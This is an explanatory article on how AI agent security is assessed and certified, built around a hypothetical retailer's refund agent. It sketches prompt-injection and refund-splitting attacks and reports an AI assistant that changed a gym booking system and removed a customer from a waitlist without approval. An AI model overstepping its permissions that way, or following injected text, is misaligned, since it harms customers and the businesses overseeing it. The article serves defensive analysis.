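# Third-party verification of AI agent security, and the risk of certifying documents instead of protection

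## What a security assessment of an AI agent claims

A security assessment of an AI agent examines how well a company guards that agent against misuse and serious mistakes. The company may do the assessment itself or bring in an outsider. Customers usually receive the result as a short document, such as a level on a maturity scale, an auditor's report or a certificate. Buyers ask for these documents because they can rarely inspect a supplier's systems themselves, and suppliers like them because they can give the same document to many customers. The practice is much older than AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from financial auditing and the certification of factories and products.

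### Agents and deployments

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools. For example, a program that looks up a customer's order, decides that a refund is due and sends the money is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the shop's returns policy is not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the term as not yet settled. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) declined to choose among the existing definitions in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents.

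Whether an agent is safe to use depends on its deployment, meaning the agent as it actually runs, with its model version, instructions, tools, permissions, data and human approvals. The same software with wider permissions is a different deployment, possibly a far more dangerous one. Often no single company sees the whole deployment. Staufer and colleagues point out that when a business builds an agent on a vendor's platform, the vendor cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

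A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent reads customers' messages and orders, and it may issue refunds of up to $200. An employee handles larger refunds. The retailer built the agent on a vendor's platform, which runs on a third company's model.

### What can go wrong

An agent inherits its vulnerability to prompt injection from the language model at its core. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where the agent will read it, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. The retailer's agent reads order notes and emails alongside the retailer's own instructions, and it cannot reliably tell which text carries authority. For example, a customer could attempt an injection by typing in the delivery-notes field that head office has approved refunds on every order. The attempt may well fail, but trying again with different wording takes almost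 no effort.

Other weaknesses are familiar from ordinary computer security, though an agent tends to make them worse. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, covers several, beginning with excessive permissions. If the retailer's agent logs in with an account that can also change customers' bank details, whoever tricks the agent can change them too. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a person with few privileges gets a trusted, more privileged program to act on their behalf.

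Attackers also steal credentials, the secret keys or tokens that agents use to prove their identity to other systems. This happens when organisations never change the credentials, share them among several agents or store them carelessly. A thief who holds the refund agent's key can send requests straight to the payment system without fooling the agent. If the $200 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, nothing stops a request for $5,000.

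Attackers can also get in through suppliers, and the agencies describe a scenario that resembles the retailer's case. A company has an agent that sorts customer-support tickets, and it adds a scheduling component from an outside vendor without properly reviewing what the component can access. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on old permission decisions, the attacker can call sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time. From there, he moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

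An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case from August in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the change. A cap on refunds would limit the damage from that sort of mistake as well as from theft.

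### Four claims about one refund limit

Such a cap is a control, a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. A document endorsing the retailer's cap may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Name | How it can be false while the claim above it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer has a written policy limiting the agent's refunds to $200 | Documentation | (first claim) |
| The retailer has configured the limit, and the limit would do its job if it worked as described | Design effectiveness | Nobody ever entered the limit in the system that pays |
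| The limit worked all year | Operating effectiveness | An engineer lifted it for a November sale and forgot to put it back |
| An attacker cannot get around it | Protection | An attacker finds a way to take the money in small amounts |

The two middle names, design effectiveness and operating effectiveness, come from financial auditing. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator's standard for examining companies' financial controls, an auditor tests design effectiveness by asking whether a control would meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed, and operating effectiveness by asking whether the control runs as designed. An assessor therefore can't judge the design of a cap from the number on a settings page without knowing what the cap is for. If the retailer wants to stop large losses but the cap applies to each refund separately,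 six refunds of $190 on a single expensive order will go through even though the control is working as designed.

The PCAOB accepts that a control can operate effectively despite occasional deviations, since no system of financial controls gives absolute assurance. This allowance suits clerical errors, which are not aimed at a control's weak spots. It suits attacks less well, because attackers look for those weak spots and can keep trying for hours.

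The records may not reveal an attack either. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when an attacker works through a trusted agent, the system logs the attacker's actions under the agent's name and the logs look legitimate. Suppose someone finds wording that gets the refund agent to pay $199 for parcels that arrived intact, and uses it 400 times. The retailer loses $79,600, but the policy exists, the cap is in place, and an auditor who samples the year's refunds for payments above $200 will find none.

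Protection is a matter of degree. A tester can report how far the attacks that someone actually tried failed or did little harm. No test could establish the fourth claim in its absolute form, that attackers cannot get around the protection.

A later claim among the four can be true when an earlier one is false. A small shop might set a hard daily cap in its payment system and write nothing down. It would have decent protection against large losses but fail any assessment that asks for a policy. The opposite case, paper compliance, is more worrying. Paper compliance means meeting an assessment's requirements in documents without a matching gain in protection, which leaves a gap between the first claim and the fourth. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a company with a limited security budget and a customer who insists on a certificate will spend the money on whatever the certificate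 requires.

Developers' public documents give some reason to take the gap seriously. Staufer and colleagues found at least one compliance standard for 25 of their 30 agents, but they found no information on third-party testing for 23 and no internal safety results for 25. HubSpot, for example, lists several compliance certifications for its agent builder and mentions a penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in) by an outside firm, but gives neither the method nor the results. The counts cover only what a buyer could see in public documents up to the end of 2025, so some of the missing tests may exist unpublished. The catalogue also leaves out agents built for a single domain, such as the retailer's.

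### Who makes the claim

Assessments also differ in how independent their author is of the company. ISO/IEC's international standard *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the usual terms. A first-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the thing being assessed, or that is itself being assessed. An outside consultant who works under that organisation's control still counts as first party. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the result, such as a payment company that sends its own security staff to question the retailer before it lets the agent move money. ISO/IEC also put regulators who protect consumers in this class. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the result.

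That last definition doesn't depend on who pays the assessor. An assessor that the retailer picks, pays and can replace next year may qualify as a third party, and so may one that an outside body appoints without asking the retailer. The first has a reason to keep the retailer happy that the second lacks, but a reader can't tell from the term "third-party assessment" which kind was used.

A self-assessment is a score or statement that an organisation produces about itself. When it is a statement of conformity, the formal term is a declaration. Accountants use "attestation" to mean an independent accountant's written opinion on a company's description of its controls, as in the SOC 2 reports that many software suppliers give customers. ISO/IEC use the word much more broadly, for any statement that requirements have been shown to be met, including the company's own. A supplier whose website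 describes its agent as "attested" could mean either.

Certification is, by definition, a third party's statement that an organisation or product meets the requirements of a named standard. A company that "certifies" itself has only made a declaration, which is why IAF titled a 2017 publication *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing*. A body that supervises assessors grants accreditation to those it recognises as competent and impartial, so a certifier holds an accreditation and its client holds a certificate.

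ISO neither certifies organisations nor accredits certifiers. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* says that the organisation writes standards and leaves certificates to others, so an "ISO certificate" always comes from another body. That body may have no supervisor, because certifiers decide whether to seek accreditation, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the accreditation bodies' association until it ceased operations on 1 January 2026, was stricter and counted a management system as certified only if the certifier was accredited. Its members had an obvious interest in that rule, but it is a sensible one for a buyer to adopt.

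An assessor's independence does not strengthen a weak claim. Certification shows that specified requirements are met, and ISO/IEC allow those requirements to be detailed or general. If the requirement is that the retailer have a refund policy, an honest, competent, accredited certifier will certify only that it has one. The retailer's own engineers are not independent, but they would learn more about the fourth claim by spending a week trying to steal from the retailer through the agent than they could from that certificate.

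### The shortage of ways to check

Fortune (2026) reported in April that the field of AI security standards is fragmented, with overlapping frameworks and competing recommendations. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda for the whole field published in July, says that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance, and ranks this problem seventh in importance. A company that runs a supplier's AI therefore cannot reliably judge that supplier's security. The agenda also warns that compliance could become "a box-checking exercise" in which organisations work on the metric without improving their defences.

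They propose repeatable audit procedures that "test actual implementation, not just documentation". They also want research into whether two assessors reach the same result, and whether organisations that score well later have fewer security incidents. They concede that reliable testing tools don't yet exist for many attacks specific to AI, so no assessor can yet verify parts of the fourth claim.

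The agenda is a structured collection of opinions from a fairly small group of experts. Researchers from Irregular, an AI security company, and RAND, a research institute, invited 30 people to scoping interviews and held five, which helped produce a first list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then met in a workshop, added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for initiatives already under way. The team calculated each project's cost-effectiveness by dividing its average importance by the product of its average effort and one plus the number of existing initiatives. The proposal for assessment and auditing protocols had the second-highest score on that measure.

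The importance ranking gives heavy weight to top marks. Before averaging, the team converted the five marks to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 outweighs nine 4s. Assessment protocols averaged 36.83, which means that roughly a third of those who scored the item gave it a 5. Opinion on it was also more divided than on the average project. The group decided only the ranking. Individual specialists wrote the chapters afterwards from their own knowledge and research, so the sentence about the lack of practical ways to verify compliance is their informed judgement, not a survey finding.

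Some of the authors also stand to gain from the recommendations. Irregular sells security assessments and audits, its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two of the authors are co-founders who hold equity in it. Gekker and colleagues disclose all this at the front, including that their recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market. RAND gave the disclosure to its peer reviewers and asked them to check whether the method favoured the conflicted parties. That is about as well as anyone can handle such a conflict, but the call for more audits still comes partly from people who sell them. The AI Agent Index, whose counts rest on public documents, gives some support to the complaint about verification. Much of the rest of the agenda concerns the theft of models from a few leading AI companies, which has little to do with a shop's refund desk, but the retailer also has difficulty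 judging a supplier.

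## Placing an organisation on a maturity scale

A maturity level is often the cheapest security document a supplier can produce. A maturity model describes a series of stages, from no organised practice at the bottom to measured and constantly revised practice at the top. To place a company on this scale, someone chooses which part of it to score, answers a list of questions about that part, converts the answers into a level by a fixed rule and compares the level with a target. With the models for AI security, an employee of the company normally does this.

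These models are very new. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)*, a blog article from a vendor of software-security tools, counts five that appeared between August 2025 and June 2026. One of them, by Accenture and Carnegie Mellon University, covers the adoption of AI in general. The four that deal mainly with security come from three bodies: OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes free security guidance), the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association) and the SANS Institute (which sells security training). The models don't all rate the same thing, so a buyer should find out what a level describes before looking at the number.

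### An agent, a programme or a practice

The Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* starts from the individual agent. It is a grid of agent types against levels of governance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), a report on the June launch, lists six agent types.

| Type | What the company runs |
|---|---|
| AT0 | AI tools that staff have adopted without approval ("shadow AI") |
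| AT1 | An assistant that a vendor fully controls |
| AT2 | An AI platform that works with the company's data but cannot run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | An agent that employees configure on a low-code platform and that acts on real company data |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges |
| AT5 | An agent that the company built, and whose identity, tools and limits it controls |

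The scale rates governance from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, nobody in the company has recognised that agents bring their own risks. At level 1, pilot projects run without defined limits on what the agent may decide. Level 2 requires formal policies, a named owner, logging and a human decision on high-impact actions, but the company monitors its agents only periodically. At level 3, the company monitors them continuously, can stop them with a kill switch and enforces its policies through software.

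The retailer's refund agent would be AT3 if employees set it up by configuring prompts and workflows, and AT5 if the retailer's engineers wrote it. The retailer then looks up the cell for the agent's type and the retailer's governance level. In a green cell, the governance suits the agent. In a yellow cell, the security staff may not see everything the agent does, and in a red cell, the company should not be running the agent at all. A company in a red cell can invest in controls designed for agents, or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough. Cutting permissions is the most useful option in the model because it costs little and directly reduces what a thief could take. A company that only wants a higher level will be tempted to write more policies instead.

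Accounts of the grid's size differ. Infosecurity Magazine lists six types and four levels, which make 24 cells, while Cycode describes nine types and five levels, which would make 45. The magazine's article mentions multi-agent and federated systems, which aren't among its six types, so its lists may be shortened. A supplier that quotes a level from this model should also give the version.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) covers a company's whole programme for securing its use of AI. It has twelve categories, including governance, identity management, application security and incident response. Each category has five levels: Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. At Level 1 a company has no capabilities specific to AI, so measurement starts at Level 2. From that level up, each category has one to three "control objectives" per level,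 or between 48 and 144 in all. A company that meets an objective is probably at or near the level it belongs to.

The Alliance suggests starting with a rough self-assessment that takes about 30 minutes. The company then sets a target level for each category and checks itself against the objectives leading to that level. The Alliance advises most companies not to aim for Level 5 in most categories, because the step up to it is expensive and often reduces risk very little.

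A companion document lists the evidence an assessor would look at for each objective, such as logs, configurations and training records, so an outsider knows what to ask for. However, a company may replace an objective with another that the company itself judges to represent the same level of maturity. Two companies at Level 3 may therefore have met different objectives. The objectives were also fairly untested at publication. In *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, Mogull (2026) wrote in May that the general structure had drawn more than 600 public comments but that the objectives had not yet been through public review.

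The Alliance says its maturity model is not meant for judging whether a particular AI project is secure. For that, it offers a catalogue of controls and a matching questionnaire. Its assurance programme, STAR for AI, is also separate from the model. A supplier could therefore truthfully report Level 4 in most categories while the one agent a customer depends on is poorly protected.

OWASP's older model, the AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA) of August 2025, grades a company's practices one at a time. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* describes eight domains, from ethics and governance to testing and operations, with three levels in each. According to a summary in SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI*, the scores come from yes-or-no questions. A practice reaches a level only if the answer is yes to every question for that level and those below it. A practice that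 also meets part of the next level gets a plus, such as 1+ for all of Level 1 and part of Level 2. The model doesn't average answers within a practice, so a yes to one question cannot make up for a no to another.

AIMA has a lightweight and a detailed variant. In the lightweight assessment, the assessor relies on interviews and a review of documents, with little verification. In the detailed one, the assessor also checks that the activities take place. For example, the assessor might go through project files and talk to staff to find out whether the company carries out its regular risk assessments, and does them well. The assessor also collects figures on how each practice performs. SecurityCareers.help describes this as moving beyond "paper compliance". It is a real improvement, although the site's examples of evidence (policy documents, training records and model evaluation reports) are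 still mostly documents. Both variants use the same scale, so a "Level 2" reported without naming the variant could mean that an assessor looked for proof, or only that somebody answered yes in an interview.

### How SANS turns fifteen answers into a stage

SANS publishes the scoring rules for its model in enough detail to work through an example. SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) takes about ten minutes and has 15 questions, five for each of three "pillars": Protect (securing AI systems), Utilize (the security team's own use of AI), and Govern (policy and oversight).

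The company scores itself from 0 to 5 on each question by comparing its practice with short descriptions. On agents' credentials, for instance, a company scores 0 or 1 if its agents share accounts or use those of people and other software. It scores 2 if some agents have their own credentials but it does not limit their access consistently. A 3 requires every agent to have its own identity, limited access and a documented human owner. A 4 requires the company to replace credentials automatically and retire those it no longer needs. A 5 requires it to give an agent permissions only when the agent needs them, depending on the circumstances.

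SANS also tells companies to score themselves no higher than 2 if they can describe what they do but cannot point to a document, policy or metric as evidence.

The tool weights the three pillar scores and adds them up. The *SANS AI Security Maturity Model eBook* (Cochran, 2026) gives default weights of 35% for Protect, 30% for Utilize and 35% for Govern. Other industry profiles use different weights, and the one for education and research puts 45% on Govern. The total corresponds to a stage from 1 (Unaware) to 5 (Optimizing), but the overall stage can be at most one above the Govern pillar and at most one above the lowest pillar. These caps are meant to stop a company from hiding a serious weakness behind a good average.

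The separate cap for Govern is redundant. Govern is one of the three pillars, so a total no more than one stage above the lowest pillar is also no more than one stage above Govern.

The lowest-pillar cap can lower a company's stage for reasons unrelated to the security of its agents. Suppose a retailer scores 5 on every question in Protect and Govern but 1 throughout Utilize, because its security team makes almost no use of AI. Its weighted total is 3.8, but the cap lowers it to Stage 2. The team's limited use of AI doesn't make the retailer's refund agent any easier to rob. The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately left the security team's own use of AI out of its model, which is the better choice for judging how well a company protects its agents.

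Some of the highest marks are for reputation, which does not make a refund limit, for example, harder to get around. A company earns a 5 for governance structure when outsiders recognise its governance and it influences industry standards, and a 5 for training when its expertise attracts talent and it mentors other organisations.

### Two retailers under the same rules

Two hypothetical retailers each have an agent that pays refunds. The documented retailer has an inventory of its AI systems, a policy on their use, a committee, a risk register and training records. Its agent has its own login and a named owner, but the login can also change customers' bank details, and the payment system accepts any amount the agent sends. The undocumented retailer's agent can only issue refunds. The payment system rejects any refund above $200 and stops paying when the day's refunds reach a fixed total.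 The engineer who set up these restrictions did not document them.

The documented retailer gives itself 2 on agents' credentials, because its limits on access are inconsistent, and 3 on the other four questions in Protect. It scores 3 on every question in Utilize. In Govern it scores 3 on two questions and 4 on the other three, because it measures compliance with its AI policy, reports AI risks to the board and tracks the results of training. The undocumented retailer can give itself no more than 2 on any question. The calculation below uses the default weights and averages the five answers in each pillar to get that pillar's score.

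| | Documented retailer | Undocumented retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Protect (35%) | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Utilize (30%) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Govern (35%) | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Weighted total | 3.14 | 2.00 |
| Limit set by the lowest pillar | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Stage | 3 | 2 |

The figures for the undocumented retailer are generous, since a company with no AI policy scores only 0 or 1 on that question. Cochran recommends Stage 3 or above for most companies that run customer-facing AI. Only the documented retailer meets that target, even though it is much more vulnerable to theft than the undocumented one.

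The weights explain most of this result. One question in Protect carries a fifth of Protect's 35%, or 7% of the total. If the documented retailer removed every permission its agent doesn't need, raising its credentials mark from 2 to 3, its total would rise by 0.07. If it scored 0 on that question, its total would be exactly 3.00, still Stage 3. From Stage 3, Cochran requires a documented human owner for every agent and proper management of agents' identities, but neither of the tool's two caps would apply to a company that had neglected both.

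Other questions in Protect should expose the weakness, especially the one on adversarial testing, in which people deliberately attack the system. A serious attempt to steal money through the refund agent would quickly reveal that its payments have no limit. But a mark of 3 requires only that the company do basic testing and match its defences to a public list of attack techniques. It could do both for its website's chatbot without testing the refund agent.

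There is still a good case for the evidence rule. In its announcement of the model, SANS Institute (2026) argues that a 30-person company at a genuine Stage 2 is more secure than an enterprise that claims Stage 3 with no documentation to prove it. The rule requires the company to support each high mark with something a colleague or customer can ask to see. Otherwise a manager could award 4s from memory and nobody could dispute them. An arrangement that only one engineer knows about is also fragile. The undocumented retailer's daily cap might be lost when that engineer leaves or the payment system next changes, because nobody else knows why it is there.

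Following the rule also takes little work for a company that already has good controls, and it makes those controls visible. In an afternoon, the engineer could write down the agent's permissions, its owner and the purpose of the caps, and the mark on credentials could then rise to 3.

But a company whose document is wrong can earn the same mark. SANS accepts "a document, policy, or metric", and these differ greatly as evidence. A policy records an intention, while a monthly count of refunds that the payment system refused comes from the control itself and is much harder to produce if the control doesn't exist. The rule treats them alike. It also gives a 2 to both the retailer with strict but unwritten limits and a retailer that has limited a few of its agents and forgotten the rest. SANS's comparison between the small company and the boastful enterprise is therefore persuasive about unsupported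 claims, but it doesn't settle how to rank good undocumented controls against good documents that have no controls behind them.

### Who checks the answers

The SANS tool's evidence rule is an instruction to the person filling it in, who decides whether adequate evidence exists. No outside body checks that decision. The Cloud Security Alliance's model and OWASP's grid are also normally used for self-assessment.

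In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, a post on a site for software developers, Saleme points out that two companies can claim the same level on OWASP's grid with very different evidence. Both may put themselves at governance level 3, one on the word of its own staff and the other after an independent attack on its systems with published results. Saleme proposes a third axis for the kind of evidence behind each claim. For example, a tester who sees a payment service refuse an oversized request at the point of entry may report that refusal, but may not conclude that the limit still holds when the money moves. The proposal is one individual's blog post, but the omission is real, and adding a few words to the level, such as "self-assessed" or the name of whoever checked, would easily repair it.

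Cycode complains more broadly that almost every AI security maturity assessment relies on what companies report about themselves. Companies may exaggerate, and many also don't know which AI tools and agents they have. Cycode cites survey data in which 90% of organisations claimed to have visibility into their AI, while 59% confirmed or suspected that staff were using unapproved tools. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 49% gave both answers. In Cycode's own survey of 400 organisations, all had AI-generated code in their software, but only 19% claimed full visibility into where and how they used AI. Cycode sells tools for finding AI use, so it benefits from this concern. Even so, a retailer that has forgotten an agent will leave it out of its answers and get a higher score as a result.

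Cycode recommends leaving a level blank unless a named person can produce the evidence for it within one business day. This is usefully stricter than the SANS rule because a particular person must produce a particular item, not just believe that a document exists. The documented retailer would still pass, because its documents are in excellent order.

### The Pentagon's attempt at an outside check

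The US Defense Department has tried to solve the problem of self-reported scores among its own suppliers with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC dates from 2019 and covers ordinary computer security, not AI agents in particular. Unlike the four AI maturity models, it doesn't let suppliers choose their own target. Their level depends on the information they handle, and the requirements at each level are fixed.

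Companies at Level 1 assess themselves. Level 2 is for contractors that hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. It has 110 requirements, taken from the US government standard NIST SP 800-171. *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports the department's estimate that about 37% of defence companies would need Level 2. That total includes 35% that would need an outside assessment and 2% that could assess themselves. Companies repeat the assessment every three years, and outside assessors need authorisation from the programme's accreditation body. Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to resist persistent and skilled attackers, and a government assessment centre carries out the assessment, according to SecurityWeek.

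The department planned to introduce all this in phases. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2 would have made outside assessment at Level 2 a condition of new contracts from 10 November 2026. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2, keeping the self-assessments but dropping the plan to require third-party certification (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*).

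The Pentagon suspended CMMC Phase 2 because of its cost. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) describes government research suggesting that the rule would drive many businesses out of defence work and cost small businesses an estimated $7 billion or more. Officials said they wanted to keep those companies and reduce red tape, not to lower security. The underlying requirements still apply. Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, notes that Phase 1 remains in effect and that contractors must still protect the information they hold.

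The department also asked contractors for their views and received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the respondents supported the pause. That is unsurprising, since many of them would have had to pay for the assessments. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, objected that the programme concentrates too much on a single point in time. This objection applies even more strongly to AI agents, whose models, instructions and permissions can change many times in three years. But it is a reason to check more often, not to rely on self-assessment, because a company's own score goes out of date just as fast as an assessor's.

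Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, disagreed, writing in August that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard (*CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, 2026). In late October, the task force leading the review set out several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Phase 2 was still on hold that autumn when the security firm Hive Systems analysed 997 of the contractors' responses in *CMMC Pause*. For now, the department relies on self-assessments and on evaluations that it leads itself.

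### A score of 104 that should have been −142

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be. Under the Pentagon's scoring method, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203. In 2021 MORSECORP reported a score of 104, which meant it admitted to missing at most six requirements.

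The following year the company hired an outside auditor, who scored it at −142 and found that it failed to meet 78% of the requirements, or about 86 of the 110. In its coverage of the settlement, the cybersecurity news site The Record gives the bottom of the scale as −210 and reports that MORSECORP took nearly a year to send the government a corrected score. By then investigators had subpoenaed the company.

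In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had submitted false or fraudulent claims for payment on Army and Air Force contracts while knowing that it had not complied with their cybersecurity requirements (Justice Department, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls it the first False Claims Act settlement based on a defence contractor's failure to re-evaluate its self-assessment score and update it promptly.

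The self-assessment system missed the error. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* explains that the company's own auditor found it and that the head of security, Kevin Berich, brought the case to the government. Berich sued under a provision that lets private individuals bring a case on the government's behalf. If he had kept quiet, the score of 104 might have stood for much longer.

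This case shows that a self-reported score can be off by 246 points on a 313-point scale, even when the requirements are fixed and a false claim carries heavy penalties. The four AI maturity models have looser criteria. A retailer that exaggerates its SANS stage to a private customer also runs no risk under the False Claims Act, which protects the government's money, although the customer might sue for misrepresentation. A single case cannot show how common errors in self-reported scores are, and the cases that reach prosecutors are likely to be among the worst.

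### What an outsider can verify

A buyer who receives only an agent's maturity level cannot verify it today, but an outsider who has the company's cooperation can verify many of the answers behind it. Suppose the payment company from the earlier example wants to check the documented retailer's Stage 3. It could ask for the 15 marks and recalculate the total in a few minutes. It could then ask for the list of permissions attached to the refund agent's login and, in a test copy of the system, use that login to change a bank account number. If the change goes through, the payment company has learned that the login can alter bank details, which it could not have learned from any stage. The Cloud Security Alliance's lists of evidence and the detailed variant of AIMA provide similar starting points for a check.

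Confirming the level as a whole is harder. SANS, OWASP and the Alliance present their models chiefly as planning tools for a company's own use. A consultant who signs off on a Stage 3 rating is giving a professional opinion without the authorisation that a CMMC assessor needs. On the Alliance's scale, the consultant may also be measuring against objectives that the client has rewritten. Cochran says that SANS validated its model through field assessments with practitioners and an expert panel review. Those are sensible ways to find out whether companies can use the model, but they don't establish that companies at higher stages suffer fewer breaches.

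Even a correctly verified level would usually describe the whole company, while the buyer wants to know about one agent. OWASP's grid comes closest to providing that information because the company applies it to each agent separately. On the SANS scale, a buyer should ask for the marks on AI inventory, agents' credentials and adversarial testing, and the evidence for each mark as it applies to that agent. A supplier that followed the evidence rule will already have the documents.

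## Choosing a certificate and knowing what its auditors examine

An audit report or a certificate usually has an advantage over a maturity level because someone outside the company has examined the evidence. What they examine depends on the scheme. A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that a company describes in its own words. A certifier for ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 checks how the company manages its risks. AIUC-1 covers one particular agent, including how it responds to attacks. These schemes therefore differ greatly in how much they help a payment company that wants to know whether thieves could steal from the retailer through its refund agent.

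### SOC 2 and the company's own description

A SOC 2 report contains a licensed accountant's opinion, so strictly speaking no company is "SOC 2 certified". The accountant compares the company's controls with the Trust Services Criteria, published by the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only the security criteria are required. Processing integrity would matter a great deal for refunds, since it concerns whether a system handles transactions completely, accurately and with proper authorisation. The retailer can still leave it out of its SOC 2 report.

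Each criterion sets a goal, such as restricting access to those who need it, and the company chooses the controls to meet that goal. The company also writes the description that the auditor tests. If the retailer writes that its payment system rejects any refund above $200 that the agent requests, the auditor will look for that limit. If it writes instead that a manager reviews the agent's refunds every month, the auditor will look for evidence of those reviews.

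The auditor must also judge whether the chosen controls are good enough to meet the criterion, so a company can't just describe whichever controls are easy. But no criterion mentions prompt injection. In the independent review *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Zeltser says such agent-specific risks are outside SOC 2's scope. The retailer may still include controls against them, and the auditor will then test those too.

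A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. The auditor reads the description, looks at the refund limit in the payment system and gives an opinion on whether it would work as intended. A Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness, meaning whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. The auditor collects evidence from the whole period and lists each test with its result. A buyer who receives only a Type 1 report would not learn from it that an engineer lifted the refund limit during the November sale.

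Even a Type 2 auditor could miss that sale, because auditors rarely check every transaction. Suppose the agent paid 40,000 refunds in the year, and 400 of them exceeded $200 while the cap was off. For something that happens many times a day, auditors commonly sample 25 instances. A random sample of 25 refunds has a 78% chance (0.99 to the power of 25) of including none of the 400. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would need to sample about 300.

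When software enforces a limit, many auditors check the setting once and then test how the company approves changes, instead of sampling transactions. They do this because software does the same thing every time until somebody alters it. This is sensible for a payment system but works less well for the agent, because a language model can give different responses to the same message, and its behaviour may change when the supplier updates the model, even if the retailer has changed nothing.

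A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, but it describes a period that is already over, and customers generally expect a new report every year. Many companies show their auditor the results of a penetration test, but the criteria do not require anyone to attack the agent.

The SOC 2 criteria may soon deal with AI more directly. The AICPA opened a public consultation on a revision in October (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), and comments are due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new version to be simpler and to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

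The AICPA is also revising the general standards that accountants follow in engagements of this kind. It was still discussing comments on the revisions in August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*. For now, auditors use the existing criteria, and a buyer who cares about an agent has to check whether the company's description includes it.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001

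ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are standards for management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers AI.

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate decides which part of its business the certificate will cover, lists the risks to information in that part and chooses how to treat each one. It then goes through an annex of 93 controls and writes a "Statement of Applicability", which records the controls it uses and its reasons for omitting the others. It must also audit itself and have its managers review the results. ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same pattern with 38 controls of its own and adds an assessment of how the company's AI systems could affect people and society.

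The certifier's audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor mainly reads documents and decides whether the company is ready. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and examines records to check whether the company does what its system prescribes. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier returns each year for a smaller surveillance audit.

At the retailer, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might ask who assessed the refund agent's risks, why they set the limit at $200 and what happened the last time monitoring found a problem. These questions are useful, and a company that has never thought about its agent will struggle to answer them. But the retailer decides how much risk it will accept. If it has concluded that refund fraud is a minor problem, the auditor can criticise how it reached that conclusion but does not set a stricter limit. Neither standard requires an outsider to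 try to steal a refund.

Sensiba, an accounting firm that works with all the schemes discussed so far, makes the same distinction in *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, where ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation governs AI and AIUC-1 concerns individual agents. Sensiba was promoting a new service when it announced its AIUC-1 audits, but it correctly added that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't.

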